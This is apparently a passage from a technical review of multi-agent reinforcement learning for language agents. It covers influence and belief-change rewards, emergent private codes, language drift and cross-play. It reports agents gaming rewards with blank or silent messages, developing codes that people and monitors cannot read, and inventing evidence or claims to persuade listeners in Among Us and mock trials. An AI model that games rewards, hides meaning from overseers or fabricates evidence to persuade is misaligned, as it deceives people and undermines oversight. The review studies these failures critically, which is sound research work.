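Suppose two attempts both reach the right answer and have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Each turn receives a reinforcement of 0.5 in the shorter attempt and 0.25 in the longer one. A blank reply that ends a successful exchange early therefore receives more reinforcement than a useful reply in a longer one. In successful exchanges, the formula in effect penalizes messages, although nobody set a penalty for them.

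The effect is reversed when the answer is wrong. With an advantage of −1, each turn in the shorter attempt receives −0.5 and each turn in the longer one −0.25, so training discourages the short failure more strongly. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but their theorem implies the opposite. It shows that the shorter attempt affects the model more, whether positively or negatively, unless the longer one's signal is strong enough to compensate. They write that ordinary GRPO, which averages over words instead of turns, has a similar bias that favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

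This weakens their explanation. If short and long exchanges succeed equally often on a given problem, the extra reinforcement for short successes and the extra discouragement for short failures cancel out on average. Averaging over turns favours blank replies only where short exchanges already do better, for example on problems the planner can solve alone, and it exaggerates that advantage.

The experiments suggest that the averaging matters. During the first 20 steps of training, exchanges with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than others. When Zhang and colleagues restored the averaging in the repaired system, its score fell on all four benchmarks they checked. But removing the averaging from ReMA did not fully fix the problem. Another likely cause is that ReMA gives every turn the same credit, so if the planner solves the task, training reinforces the reasoner's blank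 reply too.

### Paying the reasoner for its influence

The repaired system, Dr. MAMR, stops averaging over turns and adds two rewards. One rewards the reasoner for discarding its earlier replies and starting again when this makes a correct final answer more likely, or an incorrect one less likely. The other rewards a message for its influence on the next one. To measure this influence, a program compares how probable the next message was with the earlier message present and with it removed. It then averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning from other attempts, so that unusual wording has less effect.

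The complete advantage for a message is

outcome advantage + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart reward

after the program has put the three quantities on similar scales. But the formula for influence (equation 4 in the work by Zhang and colleagues) has the wrong sign for this purpose. It reads

influence = log p(next message without this one) − log p(next message with this one)

If a message makes the next one five times as likely, the printed formula gives log(1/5), or about −1.6. A blank message that changes nothing gives 0. Rescaling doesn't change the order of these values, so if the program followed the formula, it would give the blank message the larger bonus.

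The sign is probably a misprint. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoner's influence rose steadily with their method, which is what the opposite sign should produce. They use the same order of subtraction in the restart reward, where it makes sense because that reward tests whether removing earlier replies helps. Anyone reproducing the method should reverse the two terms in the influence formula or check the original code.

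| Model size | Team before training | Single agent after training | ReMA team | Repaired team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.63 | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion parameters | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion parameters | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

The repaired team had the best average score at every model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the influence bonus lowered the score on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, from 52.34 to 45.31 per cent. Restoring the averaging instead lowered it to 47.85, and removing restarts lowered it to 50.58. The repaired team also had an advantage over ReMA because Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples of restarts prepared with GPT-4o. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the version without restarts still beat ReMA's 42.58.

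Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model score the quality of each turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking but do not describe what the agents did to earn high scores. Their printed formula adds these scores to the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities, which controls the size of each training update, instead of to the advantage. If their code did the same, this could have destabilised training without any reward hacking.

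### Empty messages that still have an effect

An influence bonus with the correct sign should discourage blank replies and copies. A blank reply gives the next agent little to respond to, and removing a copy changes little because the original is still in the conversation. But a message can change the next one without contributing to the solution. For example, the reasoner could ask the planner to restate its plan as a numbered list. The list would be much less likely without the request, so the reasoner would earn a high influence score without doing any mathematics. A confident mistake could score well for the same reason.

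The main protection is the outcome advantage, which has ten times the weight of the influence bonus. If empty requests lead to more wrong answers, training should discourage them. But when the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, every attempt matches the group average and the outcome advantage is zero, so the influence and restart rewards alone determine which messages training reinforces. Averaging over similar messages doesn't help, because a stock request that reliably changes the next message will still have a high average.

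Zhang and colleagues did not report agents exploiting the bonus in this way, and the higher accuracy suggests that the bonus helped more than any such messages hurt. But accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the reasoner's new messages were useful. To find out, a researcher could replace them with equally influential requests that contain no reasoning and see whether the team still reaches the right answer.

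A designer could also make the influence reward depend on whether the influence was beneficial. *MAGIC* (2026) measures influence over several steps and rewards it selectively, using a gate based on advantage. If the gate opened only when an attempt went better than expected, an empty request in a failed attempt would earn no reward. The same request could still earn a reward if the planner then solved the problem alone.

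## Private codes that win the game

Agents can fail to do what the designer intended even when nobody adds a message reward. The team return is then the proxy reward, because it doesn't measure whether people can understand the messages or whether the messages work in new situations and with new partners. The messages in these cases carry information that the listener uses, unlike the ignored messages in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games. Agents may even earn the highest possible return with a private code.

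### A codebook instead of a language

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* with a game about 64 objects. Each object has one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid. An answerer sees the object. A questioner can't see it but has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and the answerer doesn't know which two. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the questioner gets both attributes right and −10 otherwise.

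The symbols start without meanings. People would probably use one symbol for "colour?" and another for "red", and could then discuss an object they had never seen. Such a language is compositional: its parts keep their meanings when speakers combine them. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest to find out how well their codes generalised.

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right, training objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
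|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. It had 4,096 possible pairs for 64 objects, so it didn't need to give individual symbols their own meanings. The questioner learned this codebook, which had no entries for new objects.

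The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, one for each attribute and each value, but the agents still didn't use them that way. The questioner announced both attributes with its first symbol. The answerer used its two symbols together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, and the second symbol had no meaning without the first.

A compositional code appeared only when the answerer was limited to four symbols and had no memory of the previous round. Since it could no longer tell the rounds apart, each of its answers had to mean the same thing in both. When the question was about colour, for example, symbol 1 always meant blue.

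All three codes earned perfect scores in training, so the team return gave the agents no reason to prefer the general one. The restrictions helped by ruling out other codes, but an answerer without a memory would be a poor partner in a longer conversation. The last step changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The test was also small, with about 78 questions (13 new objects with six possible tasks each).

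Later work suggests that compositional codes may help new listeners learn them more than they help agents describe new objects. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) cites a study of small recurrent networks that found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it generalised. But new listeners learned the more compositional codes more easily, even when their networks had a different design.

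### Communicating about pictures of nothing

A code can also work on new inputs without meaning what people would expect. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which a speaker and a listener see two pictures of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The speaker knows which picture is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the listener tries to pick the target. In one version, both agents see the same two pictures. In the other, the listener sees different pictures of the same kinds of object, which should push the agents to communicate about the kind of object rather than details such as patches of brown.

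Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on random numbers instead of pictures. An agent that guessed would be right half the time.

| Agents trained with | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents evidently didn't need to recognise objects to win. When the researchers swapped the target and the other input in pairs of noise inputs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99 per cent of the pairs. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs, such as which had more of some property, rather than naming either one.

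The agents had also developed a shared, odd sense of which pictures were similar. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82, out of a maximum of 1, in the game's image-recognition network, but −0.27 in the speaker's network. Pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the image-recognition network and 0.94 in the speaker's.

Bouchacourt and Baroni go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the agents hadn't extracted any information about kinds of object. Agents trained and tested with different pictures chose correctly 83 per cent of the time, so they must have used some property that pictures of the same kind of object share. Still, a person couldn't tell from the agents' symbols that the target was a beaver.

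*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares private codes to hashes, short strings computed from an image's pixels that identify it without describing it. In the study's game, the listener had to pick the target from 128 images. Having that many images requires a more informative message, but a longer hash would be enough.

### English that only the listener understood

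Agents that start with human language can still develop a private code. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two networks separately on human translations, a speaker that translated French into English and a listener that translated English into German. They then trained the two together, with the listener translating the speaker's output. The speaker's reward was the log probability that the listener gave to the correct German sentence, and it included no measure of whether the speaker's output was still English.

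The researchers measured both translations with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for likely English and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

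Joint training improved the German but made the English much worse, a clear case of language drift. Messages became repetitive, and one speaker wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation had "child". No training data linked the two words, but the listener had learned the new meaning and could translate a message about a "punk" into a correct German sentence about a child.

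Training only the listener raised the German score by 6.1 points without changing the English. Training the speaker as well added another 2.1 points but lowered the English score by 14.8.

The two repairs improved both the English and German scores, so the agents didn't need bad English to produce good German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards helped by narrowing the range of codes the speaker could try. They also explain that rewarding likely English isn't enough, because a speaker could earn that reward by using the sentence "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The picture reward makes this harder, because the message has to match an image of what the French sentence describes.

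### Partners from different training runs

A private code becomes a practical problem when an agent meets a new partner. Designers usually train teams by self-play, in which copies of the same learner, or learners trained together, play all the roles. Cross-play tests whether their conventions are private by pairing agents from separate training runs, with no chance to learn any further. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix

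X(i, j) = J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where J is the team return when policy i plays with policy j. The self-play scores lie on the diagonal, and the cross-play scores fill the rest.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the gap between these scores with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Matching on any of nine levers pays 1, matching on the tenth pays 0.9, and different choices pay nothing. Agents trained together can agree on one of the nine and earn 1. But nothing in the game distinguishes these nine levers, so another training run may settle on a different one. If all nine are equally likely, agents from different runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn much more by choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one both can identify from the rules.

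Self-play rejects this lever because 0.9 is less than 1. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds it by randomly relabelling the nine equivalent levers for each player during training. If both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability q, their expected reward is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

however they divide the remaining probability among the other levers. This is 0.11 when q is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when q is 1. Symbols with no prior meaning are interchangeable in the same way, so agents trained together can assign them meanings that outsiders have no way to guess.

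Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and can give hints about a card's colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and paired them in every combination.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
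|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with an extra prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores were almost identical, so the team return did not show the difference. In one failed pair, a speaker hinted at the fifth colour to mean that its partner should discard the first card, but the partner took this as an instruction to play the second. The extra task of predicting whether a card was playable or safe to discard encouraged agents to rely on the literal information in hints.

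Twenty members of a board-game club then played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a standard self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Agents from one training method can therefore score well together even when they score poorly with people.

The same gap appears in recent work on simulated robots. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained an aerial observer to tell a ground vehicle which of four sectors contained its goal. Observers and vehicles that had trained together succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time. Those paired from different runs succeeded 14.4 per cent of the time, less often than a scripted controller that used no messages (24.2 per cent). Chauhan and Bera tried to translate between the codes, but at least 77 per cent of the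 gap remained, so the codes differed in more than their choice of symbols.

### What the repairs cost

Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled. Other-play agents' scores also fell further in three-player Hanabi, from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a much smaller gap for its own method, which at its first level trains agents to use no conventions.

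Another approach is to train an agent with varied partners. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. The lever game shows why, since a whole population can agree on the third lever. The partners have to use different conventions, so a designer has to train many of them separately, and the agent may still meet a convention that none of them used.

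When agents start with human language, a designer can penalise them for leaving it:

total reward = team reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL penalty has an advantage over Lee and colleagues' reward for likely English, which doesn't depend on the situation. A speaker that swapped "left" and "right" would lose little of that reward. It would lose much more under the KL penalty, because the original model would rarely have written "left" in a situation that called for "right". But the penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes, and β is hard to set. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that jointly trained language models in a game of hidden roles stopped using English within a few iterations when the penalty was too small.

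A larger penalty can reduce the reward agents can earn. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that any limit on drift lowers the highest expected reward a model can reach. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning became more readable but less accurate after its developers penalised it for mixing languages.

The theorem does not establish that a model's language becomes unreadable, because Sullivan and Koller measure the KL divergence between human language and the model's whole output, including its final answer. To earn the maximum reward, a model has to put all its probability on the right answer, while the human distribution leaves some on wrong ones. The divergence therefore grows without limit even if the model explains itself in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answer alone can account for the divergence, but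 they still count this as language drift. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, keeping the messages closer to English raised the task score.

Designers can also alternate self-play with supervised training on human messages. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) studies this combination. The supervised steps move words back towards their human meanings, and self-play teaches the agents to use them for the task. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised training keeps drift below a fixed limit and that rewarding only correct answers does not, but their proof doesn't cover a mixture of the two. The approach needs human examples that suit the task, and too much imitation can hinder learning from the team return.

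Another option is to keep the listener fixed, so that it cannot learn new meanings such as "punk" for "child". *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that this largely prevents drift in meaning, although a speaker can still learn to exploit oddities in how the listener responds. The team also loses any benefit of a listener that adapts.

Grounding messages in pictures requires a suitable image for every training example and a separate model to judge the match. It also helps little with messages about plans or other things a picture can't show. Pictures were not enough by themselves in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the English score was only 14.20 without the reward for likely English.

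### Language models trained together

The older findings partly apply to large language models. A team return can still leave the meanings of words undetermined, but models that already share a human language don't always develop a private one.

The most direct evidence comes from Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, who studied pairs of language models trained to explain another model's internal activity. A writer receives a list of numbers that represents this activity and describes it in English. A reader then tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description, and the pair's score depends on how close it gets. Suppose that the writer applies some consistent relabelling σ to its messages, for example by swapping "trademark" and "copyright", and the reader reverses it. Then

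(reader ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ writer) = reader ∘ writer

where ∘ means applying one step after another, from right to left, so the second bracket stands for writing a message and then relabelling it. The reconstruction is the same, so no score based on it can tell whether the words have kept their ordinary meanings.

To test for private conventions, Denamganaï gave each writer's messages to the reader from the other pair. With a Qwen model as the writer, the outside reader interpreted the messages as well as the original reader did. With a Gemma model, the original reader did better on some tests, a sign of private conventions. Both writers first had supervised training on English explanations, which may have limited their drift toward a private code.

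The main weakness of these explanations was missing detail rather than private conventions. When a separate language model used them to pick out a true description of a conversation from altered versions, they closed only 12 per cent of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25 per cent for Gemma. Giving the model the conversation itself closed at least 92 per cent. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. As in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game, the agents could do well in training without conveying the details that people would want.

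A model's language can drift even when it trains without a partner. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer, and compared them with versions that had learned from worked solutions. Other models then read part of the working and guessed the answer. Guessing was harder when the working came from a Llama or Gemma model trained on answers alone, even for copies of that model trained in the same way from different random seeds. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, but the working may instead have become harder for any reader to follow. The Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no drift.

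Language models can also have clashing conventions without any joint training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave them a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a free signal. The other player earns the team 10 points for a correct guess about the animal and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, for a safe total of 5. If strangers are equally likely to use either meaning of the light, and always guess, signalling earns them 0 on average.

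Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and did well when paired with itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it revealed the animal in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from 75 per cent. It then switched on the light whatever it saw, so the signal carried no information. More advanced models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 did. But when the researchers gave both players the same written principles for coordination, the models consistently took the safe 5.

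Codes that work between language models may work less well with people. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models prompted to invent their own codes often understood those codes better than people did. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of models settled on consistent descriptions over repeated rounds, but pairs of a person and a model remained less accurate than pairs of people.

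Shared human language seems to make language models better partners than the older Hanabi agents. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two models of different ability and found that the teams scored between the two models' self-play results, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Anthropic's Fable wrote a Hanabi-playing program that scored 14.87 with a bot that follows human players' conventions. An agent trained by off-belief learning scored 5.19 with the same bot. Once Fable had a written description of the conventions, its score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scored with a copy of itself.

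## Rewarding a speaker for changing beliefs in a game of hidden roles

The influence reward credits a speaker for any change in a listener's behaviour, including a harmful one. A designer who knows the right answer during training can instead reward only changes in belief towards it. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where small language models learned to play a version of the video game Among Us. Their agents won far more often than untrained ones, but also invented evidence against the player who really was guilty.

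### Four crewmates and an impostor

In the standard version, four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms, and only the impostor knows everyone's role. Crewmates have tasks to finish and can't see their surroundings while working on them. The impostor kills crewmates but has to wait between kills. A crewmate who finds a body can report it, which brings the survivors together for a discussion. Each survivor speaks twice, using up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and then they vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the impostor or completing every task. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

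Crewmates receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some reward for completing tasks. These rewards are poor feedback on a discussion because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly while the others eject the impostor. The researchers therefore had the game program survey the living crewmates before each discussion and after every message by reading the probability that each crewmate's language model assigns to voting for each player. The survey does not affect the game.

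The first use of these surveys is to train listeners. The program knows who the impostor is, so it can calculate

listening loss = −log p(true impostor)

The loss is the surprisal of the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, a crewmate that assigns a probability of 0.25 to the impostor has a loss of 2 bits, and one that assigns 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, without human examples. This training raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 20 to 62 per cent. A model more than four times as large reached only 65 per cent.

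### The speaking reward

No such correct answer exists for what a crewmate should say, so Sarkar and colleagues trained speakers by reinforcement learning. They added up the probabilities that all living crewmates gave to the true impostor, and rewarded the speaker for the change in this sum:

speaking reward = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

where B is the sum. They trained impostors with the opposite sign, rewarding them for lowering the crew's belief in the right answer. Over a whole discussion the changes telescope, so players can't raise the total by repeatedly misleading and correcting the crew.

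Suppose that in a slightly larger game the impostor, Red, has killed one crewmate, leaving Blue, Green, Yellow and Purple. Green, Yellow and Purple each have four suspects and give each one a probability of 0.25. Blue tells them, "I saw Red leaving the room with the body," and they raise their probability for Red to 0.6. In one version of the story Blue saw this, and in the other Blue was doing a task, saw nothing and merely suspects Red.

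| What Blue saw | Blue's belief in Red | Sum before | Sum after | Speaking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red leaving the room | 0.9 | 1.65 | 2.70 | 1.05 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.15 | 2.20 | 1.05 |

Blue's own belief is part of the sum, but it is the same in both versions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The invented report gets the same reward as the true one.

### How often the crew won

The untrained models won fewer than 20 per cent of their games on a two-by-two grid. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards raised the win rate considerably, but the crew still couldn't identify the impostor. Even a model that had already learned to listen soon went back to voting for everyone with equal probability when trained this way. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate much further, and the full method, which also includes the speaking reward, won about twice as often as plain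 reinforcement learning.

The speaking reward added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that language models already share their suspicions in discussions, so a crew benefits as soon as its members learn to interpret them. In Eccles and colleagues' digit task, symbols started without meanings, so speakers had much more to learn. Even the small gain may not come entirely from the speaking reward, because the researchers also changed the weight of the listening loss to keep training stable. It was 3.0 in the full method and 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward.

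The researchers then trained impostors against the crew, trained the crew against the new impostors, and repeated the process. The crew's win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 across training runs. The impostors learned to accuse other players in the same style as the crew. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, which sometimes helped the impostor.

### Evidence that nobody saw

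Trained crewmates usually named a suspect, which made others more likely to vote against that player. The crewmates also gave reasons that looked like observations from the game, such as a player leaving the room where the body was. Some of these reasons were false, and Sarkar and colleagues write that crewmates often "simply make up evidence and state whatever is most convincing" to get the right player ejected.

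In one sample game, Yellow found Purple's body. Green first said it didn't know anything, but later said that Red had killed Blue in a different room. But Blue was alive, and agreed in the next message that Red was the impostor. The crew ejected Red, who was in fact the impostor.

Green's statement looks more like confusion than a calculated lie. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether small models fail to recall events or whether larger ones would do the same. They don't report how often crewmates invented evidence, or whether crews trained without the speaking reward did so less often. The study therefore doesn't establish that the reward caused the false statements.

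The reward wouldn't discourage them because its formula compares the listeners' beliefs with the true answer and doesn't include what the speaker said. Using the true answer protects against speakers earning reward for turning the crew against an innocent player. Rewards that don't depend on the true answer can be easier to game. In training for Avalon, another game of hidden roles, *AVCORP* (2026) replaced two rewards that agents could maximise without identifying the evil players. The new rewards compared the agents' suspicions with the actual roles.

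The speaking reward also encourages exaggeration. Suppose Blue thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Red is the impostor. An invented sighting earns 1.05 if Red is guilty. If Red is innocent, the other listeners raise their belief in Red to 0.6, and Red, knowing better, turns on Blue to the same extent. If they all divide the remaining 0.4 equally among the other three suspects, each listener's belief in the real impostor falls from 0.25 to 0.13, and Blue loses 0.35. On average Blue can expect

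0.4 × 1.05 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21

If Blue instead admits it has only a suspicion, and this moves the listeners to Blue's own estimate of 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The reward is proportional to the change in probability, so it favours making listeners as certain as possible whenever Blue's guess is better than chance.

Rewarding the change in the logarithm of the probability would remove this incentive. With logarithms to base 2, sharing the honest suspicion would earn 0.23 bits on average, while the invented sighting would lose 0.12. But a false report that moved listeners' probability to 0.4 would still earn as much as the honest suspicion.

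Other language models also respond more strongly to a confident accusation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, showed 40 model configurations 1,224 messages from Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find the wolves among them. The models reported how their suspicion of the accused changed, on a scale from −3 to +3. A villager's direct accusation raised suspicion by 0.98 on average, compared with 0.49 for a milder expression of suspicion. Direct accusations may sometimes have come with better evidence, but a speaker rewarded for changing beliefs would learn to use them either way.

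### When a listener relies on the reasons later

Inventing evidence against the real impostor can help the crew win. In the Among Us experiments, the game ended when the crew ejected the only impostor, so nobody had to rely on that evidence afterwards. Training therefore never exposed the crew to the later effects of inventing it.

In a game with two impostors, Red and Orange, these effects could be serious. Suppose Blue makes its story more convincing by adding that Orange was there and also saw Red leave. The crew correctly ejects Red, but it now believes Orange has an alibi and starts the next discussion trusting an impostor. A reward for raising the crew's belief that Red is an impostor would not penalize Blue for making the crew trust Orange.

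The correct verdict also makes Blue look like a reliable witness. Yang and colleagues found that when models already trusted an accuser, the accusation influenced them about equally whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted accusations from wolves they already distrusted, but a listener has little reason to distrust a speaker whose last accusation was correct.

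False statements can also keep spreading after the speaker has left. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial observations of an object's movements and asked them to work out where it ended up. One agent was a key witness. A majority of the others found the right location in 72.5 per cent of runs when everyone was honest, and in 14.2 per cent when the witness gave false testimony. The witness was trying to hide the answer, so this drop doesn't measure the harm from a crewmate who accuses the right player for an invented reason. In further runs, honest agents continued to pass on the false testimony after the witness had left the discussion.

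### The crew that stopped talking

The agents also found ways to win without a discussion. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes produced only blank lines on their turns to speak. The impostor was then the only player talking, and the crew voted it out. In another strategy, the crewmates waited together in the starting room, where they could either witness the murder or eject whoever left. These strategies won almost every game in the first round of training, but they would fail against an impostor that knew about them.

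The speaking reward can reinforce the silent convention. After one death in the standard game, three crewmates and the impostor are left, so each crewmate has three suspects. If everybody follows the convention that only an impostor speaks, and the crewmates know this, a blank line becomes a private code that proves a crewmate's innocence. When the first crewmate sends one, the other two raise the probability they assign to the real impostor from 1/3 to 1/2, and the silent crewmate earns a reward of 1/3 (1/6 from each).

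Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by freezing one crewmate, which kept the policy it had learned from listening alone while its partners continued to train. A crew that voted out everyone who spoke would then often eject the frozen crewmate. This resembles training with varied partners, although a single frozen partner adds little variety.

Two other failures affected the wording of the messages. The agents drifted from English into random tokens until the researchers strengthened the KL penalty. The agents also inserted game commands into their conversations. Each action, such as moving north or doing a task, had its own token, and reinforcement learning made these tokens more likely everywhere, including in discussions.

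The researchers corrected this with a world-modelling loss, which trains an agent to predict what it will observe next:

world-modelling loss = −log p(next observation given history and action)

Observations are written in ordinary English, so this training preserved the model's ability to write English. It also made messages resemble observations, which Sarkar and colleagues expected to help other agents understand them. But practice at writing plausible observations may also make a model better at describing events that never happened. The researchers did not test whether this training contributed to the invented evidence.

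### Belief rewards without a truthfulness term

Sarkar and colleagues considered the false statements potentially dangerous outside the game and recommended optimising for truthfulness in future work. Later systems have continued to reward influence but not truthfulness. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained teams with separate rewards for identifying hidden roles and for influencing other players' decisions as intended. For villagers in Werewolf, the second reward depends on whether others follow them in voting out a wolf. The win rate in a six-player version rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The reward penalises badly formatted answers and illegally revealing hidden information, but not false statements. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that truthfulness may need to constrain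 such rewards.

A belief-change reward can also conflict with the result the designer wants. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade simulated people to accept proposals. After each turn, a program measured how strongly the listener's model favoured "yes" over "no" on three questions, such as whether the listener was becoming more open to the proposal. The persuader received one reward for the change in the average of these measurements and another for the final decision.

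| Weight on belief change | Listeners who fully accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% |

The best model with the highest weight left listeners just as favourable as the most successful model did, but it got a commitment much less often. The three questions hardly distinguished a listener ready to accept from one that still had a condition. Among Us avoids this particular gap because its surveys measure the votes themselves.

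### Penalising false claims and false beliefs

The clearest evidence that belief rewards can increase fabrication comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They gave a model a fixed list of evidence, had it act as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and rewarded it for raising a simulated juror's belief in conviction. When jurors were initially sceptical, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The reward favoured conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, so the experiment doesn't show how much fabrication a reward for belief in the true answer would cause.

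Wei and colleagues also examined whether the prosecutor knew its claims were false. They showed each model claims that it or an earlier version had invented and asked whether the claims were true. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false, and they did worse still when answering as the prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably error rather than deliberate deception, although the reward for belief change reinforces both.

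To discourage it, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy that a language model found in the prosecutor's arguments. There were 11 types, including false information, misrepresentation and threats. The penalty reduced the average number of strategies by 56.7 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters and 55.3 per cent for one with 8 billion. It worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts, and models trained with it were less persuasive than those trained without it. Training them first on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini improved both results.

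One weakness is that the penalty applies to each type of strategy rather than each claim. A prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. Even the first invention gives it a net gain if the juror's belief rises by more than 0.3 as a result.

The models learned to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, yet they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. They were still rewarded for persuading the juror, and knowing that a claim was false did not lower the reward.

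Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had already tried measuring the listener's beliefs about individual facts. In one task, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features, such as its size. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the increase in the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of messages from the seller. A model trained to minimise it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. It also earned a lower task reward (0.40 versus 0.53), though results varied widely between conversations.

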